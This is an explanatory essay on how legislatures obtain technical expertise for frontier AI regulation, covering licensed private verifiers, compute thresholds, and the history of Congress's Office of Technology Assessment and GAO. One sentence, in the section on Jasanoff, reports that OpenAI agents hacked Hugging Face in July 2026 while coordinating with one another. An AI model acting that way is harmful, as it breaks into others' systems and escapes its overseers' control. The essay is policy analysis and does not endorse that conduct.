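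The closest American proposal to Hadfield and Clark's design is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee, a federal centre would license verifiers and could revoke their licences, and large developers would have to engage a verifier twice a year. The verifier would assess whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it. In July, Obernolte and colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the longer draft. The bill would set national standards for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

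| Design | Who sets the standard | Must developers take part? | What can happen to a bad verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Government sets outcomes; verifiers choose methods | Yes | Government suspends or revokes its licence | Academic proposal |
| Private governance (Ball) | Each private body writes its own | No, but joining brings protection from some lawsuits | It loses its licence and all its clients lose their protection | Academic proposal |
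| SB 813, California | Verifiers propose methods; the state sets criteria for verifiers | No | The state suspends or ends its designation | Law since September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Congress sets duties; a federal centre sets rules for verifiers | Yes, for large developers | The centre suspends or revokes its licence | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

### Recognising a bad verifier

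All of these designs need someone in government who can tell a careful verifier from one that runs impressive but useless tests. Without that expertise, the government again faces the novice's problem of choosing between experts, this time among verifiers. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical experts to oversee verifiers, but hope this would be easier than regulating developers directly. Their warnings include the delegated checks on Boeing's 737 MAX and the credit rating agencies that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The rating agencies had legal protection against liability for their errors and no formal government oversight.

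One reply is that the licensor can judge verifiers by results without understanding their methods. This works well for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's clients have a one in a hundred chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 99.5% chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 95% chance. A clean record therefore raises the odds that a verifier is careful by only about 5%.

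The licensor could get better evidence by testing the verifiers. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might itself attack a drone's software to test the verifier's procedures. For frontier AI, it could hide a dangerous ability in a model, give the model to each verifier, and see which ones find it. A small public team might be able to do this, but its members would need to be about as skilled as the people they were testing.

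Hadfield and Clark also argue that supervising verifiers is a smaller job, because a government might oversee five or ten of them instead of 1,000 companies. That may be true of banks or employers that use AI, but it is much less true of frontier developers, since the White House accord on outside auditors covers only six companies. A government could end up supervising as many verifiers as developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with two or three clients would struggle to support competing verifiers.

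Competition could still help the commission, because verifiers have a reason to report rivals that cheat, but they also have a reason to please the developers who pay them. Ball's answer is to make lenient verifiers risky for their clients. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence after a disaster, every developer it certified loses legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers should therefore avoid verifiers with a reputation for passing anyone.

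Ball calls this a blunt instrument. If one body had certified most of a small industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly all the leading developers to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate to do it even with good evidence of negligence. Developers who expected them to hesitate would have little reason to avoid the lenient body. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each verifier's market share, which would make a revocation less disruptive but leave each verifier with only one or two frontier developers as clients.

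## The case that authority and political will matter more than expertise

Some people think legislatures already know enough to act on frontier AI. They argue that the hardest choices are how much risk to accept and who should bear it, and that specialists cannot settle these. They also argue that lawmakers tend to ignore advice they dislike, and that a public body without legal power cannot act on what it knows. Supporters of public experts and of private verifiers, by contrast, both think public bodies mainly lack technical knowledge, though they disagree about who should supply it.

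Alexander Pascal argues in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* that policymakers do not need to understand AI "at a deep technical level" to regulate it, because they understand people and what matters to them. Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration and now runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants policymakers to decide what the technology should be for, then set incentives and accountability to match.

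### Why Congress does not act

Many of the reasons for Congress's inaction on AI have little to do with understanding the technology. Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (2026) reported in June that Congress had ceded much of its power to the executive branch and was unlikely to act without wider agreement, and that Democrats were divided over how aggressively to regulate. In August, a Fortune commentary, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), warned that a dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws could cause other legislation to fail. Senators can decide that question without knowing how a model works. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

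In Cato Unbound's *Congress Shifted to Advocacy. Can It Shift Back?* (2019), Will Rinehart disputes that the 2018 hearings with the heads of Facebook and Google, which critics often cite, show that Congress is ignorant. He accepts that some questions were confused, but notes that Senator Lindsey Graham asked Mark Zuckerberg what product a dissatisfied Facebook user could switch to. That is a basic question in competition policy, and asking it takes no technical training.

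At the Google hearing, members spent much of their time on whether search results were biased against conservatives. Critics thought this showed that the members did not understand search engines. Rinehart instead thinks they focused on bias because politicians care how they appear in the results, and because congressional offices have shifted from policy analysis towards communication. According to a press account he quotes, one member kept insisting that Google manipulated the results after hearing otherwise, so a better briefing might not have changed his mind. Rinehart concludes that more technical advice would make a marginal difference at best, although he doesn't consider his argument decisive.

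Congress is partly responsible for its own lack of expertise. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Zach Graves, who wants Congress to rebuild its technical capacity, told Harvard's Ash Center that congressional support agencies had lost about 40% of their staff since 1989 and committees about 38%. He blames political incentives. Hiring experts therefore takes political will, and members who see no benefit in expert advice may cut funding for it again.

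### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take a principle from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people (10⁻⁴ per person per year), which he considered similar to the risks of ordinary life. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor stays below that limit, but they can't calculate whether the limit should be 100 deaths or 10.

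A total measure of harm does not show how the harm is distributed. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. The number of lost days is the same, but many people would think the first case is worse. Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, argue that governments have never agreed on limits on acceptable risk for AI, and that companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead.

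Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar who studies how societies use science, doubts that experts can keep their measurements free of value judgements. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), she gives the example of toxicity tests, which became more refined but still assumed that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. She wants officials to ask what a technology is for, who will be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know. AI testers could make a similar mistake by examining agents one at a time. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were communicating with one another. However, it may take an expert to notice what a test leaves out.

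### The deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that people disagree with experts, or fail to act, mainly because they lack information. If it were true, better briefings should produce agreement. Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* argues that the model has worked poorly with the public. Surveys in the United States and Britain found little or no improvement in scientific literacy despite long-running education efforts, and giving people evidence against vaccine myths mostly failed.

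Politicians may be no easier to persuade. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians for *The Role of Evidence in Politics*. In one, they showed politicians figures on two suppliers of a public service and asked which had performed better. The figures supported only one answer, and some politicians received more evidence than others. The researchers expected extra evidence to weaken the influence of existing attitudes, but it strengthened that influence.

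A study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities provides evidence against this view. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found that mayors changed their beliefs when they learned about research findings. Telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But J-PAL cautions in *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions* that the belief experiment dealt with a topic that was not politically charged in Brazil, and that mayors might respond differently to a more controversial one. Evidence may therefore be more useful to a legislature choosing a format for incident reports than to one deciding whether federal law should override state law.

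Critics can also overstate the case against the deficit model. Besley and Yeo say in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* that the research shows only that textbook knowledge of science is weakly related to support for science. They cite substantial evidence that information about risks, benefits and trustworthiness can change what people believe. An explanation of what a cyber attack could do to a local hospital might move a legislator more than a lecture on how AI models work.

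### What lay people can do with expert evidence

If the central choices are about values, people without technical training should be able to make them after hearing from experts. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt doubted this in 2023, saying "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible" with AI. Stilgoe (2024), in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, replies that if AI matters as much as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies.

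Denmark has long asked lay people to judge technology. According to Participedia, the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. According to *Consensus Conferences*, the board began months before parliament had to consider a technical issue. It appointed an oversight committee of experts and interested parties, prepared background material and recruited 12 to 15 citizens. The citizens then questioned experts and reported their conclusions in time for the parliamentary debate.

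In 1992 one of these panels considered the genetic manipulation of animals. Its members attended two briefings, spent several days hearing and cross-examining experts, then deliberated among themselves. They decided it would be "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a human cancer treatment. The Context Institute reports that their conclusions influenced later legislation. The panel needed experts to explain what the methods could do, but it could judge for itself which purposes were worthwhile.

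These panels only advised. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament and concluded in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* that public participation should be a "facilitating mechanism" and not a substitute. The Danish government dissolved the board as a public body in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

A Swiss citizens' assembly applied a similar idea to AI in November 2025. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes how the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, received 734 survey responses and found 177 people willing to take part for four days. They then used a weighted lottery and replacement draws to choose 40 people with a wide range of ages,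 education and political views.

Members heard from specialists and two national politicians, questioned the experts, and narrowed eight groups of issues to five. They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In an exit survey of 39 members, respondents rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and said, on average, that they had come to view AI more favourably.

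The organisers' influence is harder to judge than these ratings suggest. The main expert speaker came from EPFL's AI centre, and one proposal asked for lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. This does not prove bias, but a panel can question only invited experts. The members did not set an acceptable level of risk for any AI model, so the assembly is better evidence that lay people can choose priorities than that they can set technical limits.

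Jasanoff warns that participation can come too late to change a decision and that openness can make a dispute worse. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, she suggests questions that a lay person could ask about any expert process, such as who chose the questions and how critics could challenge the answers. A legislator could ask a developer both questions without being able to read its code.

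### Choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Facts and values can be hard to separate in the thresholds that decide which AI models a law covers. Both the EU and California use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, while the threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.5, which would put it above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

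Compute is only a rough guide to danger, as Ball's example of reasoning models shows, and many developers do not publish how much they use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) therefore describes compute as an initial filter for identifying which models need a fuller risk assessment.

Specialists can estimate how many models each threshold would catch. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and only two exceeded 10²⁶. The lower threshold therefore covered about 28 more models. Suppose that assessing each one costs $2 million, or $56 million in total, and that the assessments might prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of that disaster by more than 0.56 percentage points:

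$56 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.0056

Whether the assessments would reduce the chance of disaster by that much is a technical question, but judging whether this is the right comparison depends on values, because developers would pay for the assessments while other people would suffer the disaster. A legislature might reasonably make developers spend far more than $56 million to protect people who never agreed to the risk.

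People who disagree about what the law is for choose different compute thresholds, and better measurements would not settle that disagreement. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), explain that regulators can set the threshold above, at or below the level of the most advanced current models. Setting it below that level is the most cautious choice, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but may burden developers unnecessarily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses the 10²⁶ threshold and counts it as an advantage that only a few companies would be affected, once or twice a year. *Keep the Future Human*, which aims to prevent superhuman general-purpose AI, suggests registering training runs above 10²⁵ and stopping those above 10²⁷.

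The technical and political parts become harder to separate when officials update a threshold, because an update that looks routine can change the purpose of the law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, so California's threshold could then cover more models than the EU's did in 2025. Officials should raise the threshold if legislators wanted to cover only the few most advanced models, but they might need to lower it if legislators wanted to cover every model above a certain level of danger, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

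The estimate of 0.56 percentage points also depends on value judgments. There is no long record of AI disasters to calculate it from, so specialists must decide how much weight to give an alarming but inconclusive laboratory test. Using compute as the measure is another choice, because it directs attention to large models. A small program that wrongly denies patients treatment would fall far below both thresholds, and Pascal thinks policymakers already give frontier models too much attention compared with AI in healthcare, finance and employment.

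### Applying a limit without being able to measure the risk

Supporters of public expertise can accept this and still reply that a limit on risk is useless without a way to tell whether a model exceeds it. Suppose a parliament adopts Starr's limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, and one team estimates a model's risk at 10⁻⁶ while another estimates it at 10⁻². The parliament has made its value judgement, but officials would allow the model's release if they believed the first estimate and block it if they believed the second.

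Starr could rely on engineering calculations for reactors, but frontier AI has no equally trusted method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems how to tie limits on acceptable risk to actual harms and how to make trade-offs when many effects are hard to measure. Until researchers solve these problems, whoever estimates the risk has much of the power over the decision.

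If a public body cannot produce or check an estimate, it may have to accept one from a company with an interest in the result. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Members of Congress already have many people willing to explain AI to them. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues. A legislator who knows what level of risk is acceptable still needs someone who does not represent a client to assess whether a model meets it.

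The claim that Congress simply chooses not to act may also be too simple. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that both this explanation and the complaint that members are not experts describe symptoms more than causes. A lack of expertise can weaken political will, since members may hesitate to give an agency powers they doubt it could use well. The argument for putting authority first is therefore strongest for general duties such as incident reporting and much weaker for decisions about releasing a particular model.

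## Whether technical advice changes what legislatures do

From the early 1970s until 1995, the US Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA gave lawmakers technology assessments, which are studies of a technology's likely effects and the policy options for dealing with them.

The complaint that led to OTA resembles today's complaint about AI developers. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money on it. Members worried most about the president's experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that executive agencies constantly "outgunned" Congress, and that members needed their own advisers so they could ask sharper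 questions.

### How OTA worked

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 placed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, with OTA's director as a non-voting member. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years, could dismiss the director early, and could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. A council made up of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies advised the board.

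An assessment usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board, or the director after consulting it, could also start a study. Ordinary members had no right to request one.

OTA's staff relied heavily on outside contractors and brought them in early to help define the question with a panel of advisers. They then gathered information, consulted experts and organised interested groups, wrote the report and sent it out for peer review. The report went to the committee that had requested it and usually to the public. It set out policy options and the case for and against each, but recommended none. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thinks this suited Congress better than the consensus recommendations of the National Academies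 (the main US scientific advisory bodies), because many members do not want to be told what to do.

OTA started with 42 staff and $2 million in fiscal year 1974. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, and for its last decade Congress capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop records.

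Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In principle, OTA's board could use its powers under the Act to subpoena an AI developer's test records, which would help give Congress information it lacks. But the Act forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, so a revived office could criticise an evaluation of a frontier model but would probably have to pay someone else to run one.

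### Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and widely known as Star Wars. Ashton Carter, a physicist and later secretary of defense, assessed the proposed space weapons for OTA. His background paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect shield was too remote to base national policy on.

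Much of the argument was about when a missile can best be destroyed and where the lasers would be at that time. The best time is the first few minutes of flight, when the missile's burning engines make it easy to see and it has not yet released its warheads. But laser stations in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any given time most are out of range of a given launch site.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that an enemy launches 1,000 missiles at once, that each missile's engines burn for 200 seconds, and that a laser station can destroy one missile every two seconds. Each station in range can destroy 100 missiles during the burn, so the defender needs ten in range. If only one station in twenty is in range at any moment, the defender needs 200 in orbit. If the enemy builds missiles that burn for only 50 seconds, the defender needs 800. A legislator with no training in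 physics could follow this reasoning and ask the Pentagon which assumptions it disputed.

The Congressional Research Service's account of the reaction relies mostly on a hostile source, a November 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Experts from the SDI office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the technical accuracy of Carter's paper. Heritage accused Carter of disclosing highly sensitive information and accused part of OTA of putting the political goal of discrediting SDI ahead of balanced analysis.

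OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, chose three analysts to review the paper. They commended it and told him not to withdraw it. The review did little to settle the dispute, because Heritage described the three as unsympathetic to missile defence, and members who distrusted OTA had no reason to trust reviewers its director had picked. Heritage was particularly worried about OTA products that the agency's bipartisan board had neither requested nor reviewed, and it singled out the missile paper for criticism. A panel chosen by the board might have been harder to dismiss.

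Congress kept funding SDI but gave it less than Reagan requested, and the United States never deployed the space lasers. These outcomes don't show how much Carter's paper mattered, because members also heard from many other critics and supporters of the plan.

The dispute's effect on OTA is easier to see. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, said that OTA had lost any pretence of being objective and called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, says in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) that the office's very visible work on subjects like SDI helped get it into trouble. Advisers who tell Congress today that a model is more or less dangerous than the White House believes could expect similar treatment.

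### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget. He argued that OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the National Academies and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. But he admitted that OTA had "done a good job".

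Some Republicans defended OTA. Senator Charles Grassley, who had sat on its board since 1987, argued that GAO was a body of auditors. In a speech quoted by Duffany, he said that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at GAO. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have reduced OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million, cut 50 of its 190 jobs and moved the rest of its work into CRS. Senate appropriators objected that a merger would substantially harm CRS. The final law, which President Clinton signed in November 1995, did not include the transfer and gave OTA only enough money to close.

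The argument that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies looks weak, because those bodies did not simply take over its work after it closed in 1995. GAO did not begin producing technology assessments until 2002. Congress commissioned more work from the National Academies after 1995, but an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. A critic could answer that Congress would have asked for more if it had missed OTA's reports.

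Critics had a stronger case that OTA was too slow. Its assessments often took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said too many arrived after Congress had decided. Supporters pointed out that OTA also provided briefings, testimony and shorter papers during its long studies.

A delay of that length would matter even more for frontier AI. If the cyber tasks that models can complete keep doubling in length every five months, they will grow about twelvefold during an 18-month study. A report on what models could do would be out of date when it was published, though one on who should pay for the damage models cause, or on how an agency should run its tests, would last longer.

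Critics also accused OTA of bias. Its board was evenly split between the parties, but committee chairs made many of the requests, and Democrats controlled every House committee from OTA's founding until 1995. Republicans could therefore suspect that Democrats were choosing the questions, even if the answers were fair. Another critic, Richard Sclove, argued instead that OTA's reports could give the misleading impression that policy analysis is free of value judgements.

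OTA's design may also have left it with few defenders. It worked mainly for its board and committee chairs, so most members had little experience of its help. Morgan wrote in 1995 that the office was small and was overlooked in the rush to cut government. Closing it saved about $22 million a year and gave the new majority a visible example of Congress cutting its own budget.

### GAO, the Congressional Research Service and fellows

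GAO now does most of the technology assessment for Congress. It produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 analysts and announced plans to expand it to 140. GAO told Duffany that the team had published almost 40 more assessments by September 2025, or about six a year.

The team also addresses the old complaint about speed. Its "Spotlights", including one on AI agents published in September 2025, explain a technology and the policy questions it raises in a few pages. A two-page explainer can help a member prepare for a hearing, but it is too short to test a developer's argument the way Carter tested the case for space lasers. The team also advises members and their staff directly, and since 2024 it has published reports on technologies that could affect Americans within ten years.

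*GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO plans to put more effort into AI from 2027 to 2032, including by judging how well AI regulation works and streamlining the hiring of AI specialists. GAO has lost many people from its information technology unit.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers requests from members and committees and writes reports on subjects before Congress. It had a science policy division from 1964, but in 1999 it moved most of the division's analysts to teams working on energy, health and other subjects. This put technical knowledge closer to the work on particular bills but left fewer analysts to study science policy as a whole.

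Technical fellowships place scientists and engineers in congressional offices, usually for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973, and TechCongress, which recruits technologists, has placed fellows since 2016. A fellow can read a draft amendment the afternoon it arrives, which no assessment office could do. But a fellow serves only one office, and that office may lose much of what it learned when the fellow leaves.

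In 2018 Congress asked for a study of whether it needed a separate source of technical advice. The National Academy of Public Administration conducted the study and found gaps in short- and medium-term reports, consultation, help with finding experts, and the monitoring of future technologies. It recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser. It did not evaluate whether to bring back OTA, because Congress was already building up GAO's team. Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman who has led many of the attempts to revive OTA, told House appropriators in testimony that Congress had strengthened the existing agencies but never created the new office.

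### Parliamentary offices in Britain and Germany

Other legislatures built smaller offices and kept them. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989 and serves the Commons and the Lords. Its best-known products are POSTnotes, short briefings that outside experts review before publication. Its board is made up of members of both Houses and outside specialists. Like OTA, it does not tell legislators which policy to choose.

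Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), founded in 1990, uses methods closer to OTA's. An outside research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and a parliamentary committee decides what it studies. TAB can also work quickly when the subject requires it. In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it gave the Bundestag a study of the chatbot and similar programs.

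These offices show that a legislature can get useful advice without an organisation as large as OTA. Their survival is weaker evidence that they change laws, because an office that writes short, neutral briefings may last by rarely contradicting anyone powerful. The Danish Board of Technology lost its public funding despite a good reputation abroad.

### The fight over GAO's budget

Moving technology assessment into GAO made it harder for Congress to abolish the work by deleting one line from a budget. It also exposed the technology team to disputes unrelated to technology. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's fiscal 2026 budget by nearly half. According to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025), Democrats called this retribution for GAO's findings that President Trump had illegally blocked spending Congress had approved. The subcommittee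 approved the bill 6–4 on party lines.

Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the cut would reduce its staff by 63%. In a letter that Duffany quotes, Dodaro said the agency would have to stop all technical assistance and invest less in science and technology. Senate appropriators instead voted to keep GAO's budget at $811.9 million (Roll Call, *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts*, 2025).

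The House cut did not become law. GAO later requested $860 million for fiscal 2027, which it described as 5.9% above the enacted 2026 level. That implies about $812 million was enacted for 2026. Even with the increase, the request would support 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

The House Appropriations Committee tried again to cut GAO's funding in May 2026, voting 34–28 for a bill that would have given it $611.9 million, a quarter less than before. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reported in November that a Senate draft would meet GAO's full request. On 8 December, negotiators from both chambers released a compromise with $861 million for GAO. *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* (Nehls, 2026) calls this another victory for the Senate, though Congress still had to pass the bill. The compromise would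 also raise spending on members' own staff by roughly a fifth, which could allow some offices to hire people who understand AI.

GAO has also had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025. The president nominates the head, and the compromise would not change that, although it would let a congressional committee choose two other officials who serve Congress. GAO reports on the executive's AI policy, and it might find it hard to remain independent if the White House helps choose its leader.

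### Attempts to bring OTA back

Members of Congress have tried to revive OTA almost since it closed. They came closest in 2019, when the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out. Takano introduced a bill that year to update the office and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. While public interest in AI rose over the next two Congresses, the number of co-sponsors fell from 51 to 31 and then to 11, according to Duffany.

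In October 2026, Takano and colleagues introduced a new version, H.R. 10946. Its co-sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has also sponsored bills on CAISI and on outside audits of developers. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year.

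The two-week limit is meant to address the old complaint that OTA was too slow. An office could explain published evidence in that time, but it could not investigate a disputed safety claim from scratch. The one-year postings have the same drawback as "tours of duty" at CAISI, since some advisers would expect to return within months to a company that Congress was thinking of regulating.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body that Congress created, drafted two bills in 2026 that instead build on existing agencies. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's technology team into law for ten years. Any member of Congress could ask the team to analyse a technology proposal from the president or a federal agency, which OTA's rules did not allow. The team would also receive "complete research independence".

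NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser's office that the 2019 study recommended. Congressional leaders would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from CRS and three from GAO's technology team. The office would brief members, help committees recruit specialists and keep a database of fellows. Technology industry leaders would contribute to its monthly briefings, which might give developers another way to present their case. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by resolution, so a majority in one chamber could remove someone whose findings it disliked. OTA's director had more protection, because the power of dismissal belonged to a board on which neither party had a majority.

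| Office or proposal | Main work | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Long assessments, mainly for committees | $21.3 million in fiscal 1995 | Act still in force; no funding since 1996 |
| GAO's technology team | Assessments, short explainers and advice | Part of GAO's budget of about $812 million | Operating |
| Congressional Office of Technology (H.R. 10946) | Reports on trends and answers within two weeks | None specified; supporters last asked for $6 million | Introduced in October 2026 |
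| Tech FUTURES Act | Gives GAO's technology team a legal basis | Would authorise $13.4 million a year | Published as a draft; not enacted |
| Tech CONNECT Act | Creates a science and technology adviser for Congress | None specified | Published as a draft; not enacted |

The commission was still looking for sponsors when it published the two drafts, which its August newsletter described as not yet introduced in Congress (NSCEB, 2026). The commission expires on 31 December 2026, so other supporters will have to take the drafts further.

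A law would give GAO's technology team firmer standing but would not guarantee its budget. Authorising $13.4 million a year only permits Congress to spend the money, and a separate spending act has to provide it. Congress closed OTA by ending its funding, leaving the law that created it unchanged. The proposed sum is also modest compared with OTA's last full budget, which was worth $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, two and a half times as much, before counting inflation since then.

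OTA's founding law is still in force, so Kinzler (2026) argues in *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* that the Congress that meets in January 2027 could revive the office without new authorizing legislation. Congress would still have to fund OTA in a spending bill, and leaders of both chambers would have to appoint a new board. Democrats will control the House, which passed the $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the House cannot enact a spending bill alone.

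Getting members to use a new office may be harder than funding it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that such an office will last if members find it useful enough to bring it their questions early and keep coming back. OTA's history supports this. Many people admired its reports, but too few members depended on them when the budget came up for a vote.

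### Experiments with lawmakers

The history of OTA cannot show what Congress would have done without it. Comparing laws from before and after 1995 does not help much, because party control, committee staff and the subjects before Congress also changed. Randomised trials avoid this problem by giving advice to some lawmakers and not others.

Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the US Congress for *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). They tested a programme that trained researchers on child and family policy to work with legislators and connected them with congressional offices. Afterwards, staff in the participating offices valued research more as a way of understanding issues than staff in the other offices did, and their members introduced bills that used more research evidence.

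The trial is better evidence than praise from satisfied readers, because the offices that received help were randomly chosen. But it measured what members wrote in bills, and most bills never become law. Members can also add research to a bill to defend a position they already hold. The result shows that regular contact with researchers can change the work of a congressional office, which is a necessary step towards changing a law.

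The Brazilian study of reminder letters for taxpayers, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, went further by measuring what governments did. It also found that mayors and other officials would pay to learn the results of research. They valued studies with larger samples more, which means many of them could recognise at least one sign of good evidence.

A Brazilian mayor who likes the evidence can order the reminder letters, but a member of the House who wants to pass a bill needs a majority of the chamber, the Senate's agreement and usually the president's signature. The letters are also cheap and have a record of success, and few people lobby against them. A proposal to delay the release of a frontier model would have none of these advantages. The Danish experiments, in which more evidence strengthened politicians' existing attitudes, may be a better guide to AI disputes that already divide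 the parties.

None of these studies tested advice about AI. Researchers could assign technical advisers to randomly selected congressional offices, then compare the questions members asked developers and the amendments they proposed with those from other offices. The results could show whether advice improves scrutiny, even if no AI bill passed during the trial. Showing whether advice improved the resulting law would take much longer.

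### How Loper Bright changed the drafting of laws

Congress has a newer reason to want technical advice. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled Chevron deference, a rule dating from 1984 that had courts accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's expertise, but they do not have to accept its reading.

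Suppose Congress requires developers to test any model that poses a "serious cyber risk" without defining the phrase, and an agency decides that it covers models that can break into a company network without human help. Under the old rule, a developer challenging this definition would have had to show that it was unreasonable, but now the developer can ask a judge to adopt a better one. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that judges would end up deciding scientific questions, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under drug law.

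Congress can prevent such a dispute by defining the risk in the statute. Members would then need to know which abilities matter, how testers measure them and how soon the definition might become obsolete. GAO or a revived OTA could help. A definition that named a particular test could protect the agency in court for a year but then no longer cover dangerous models.

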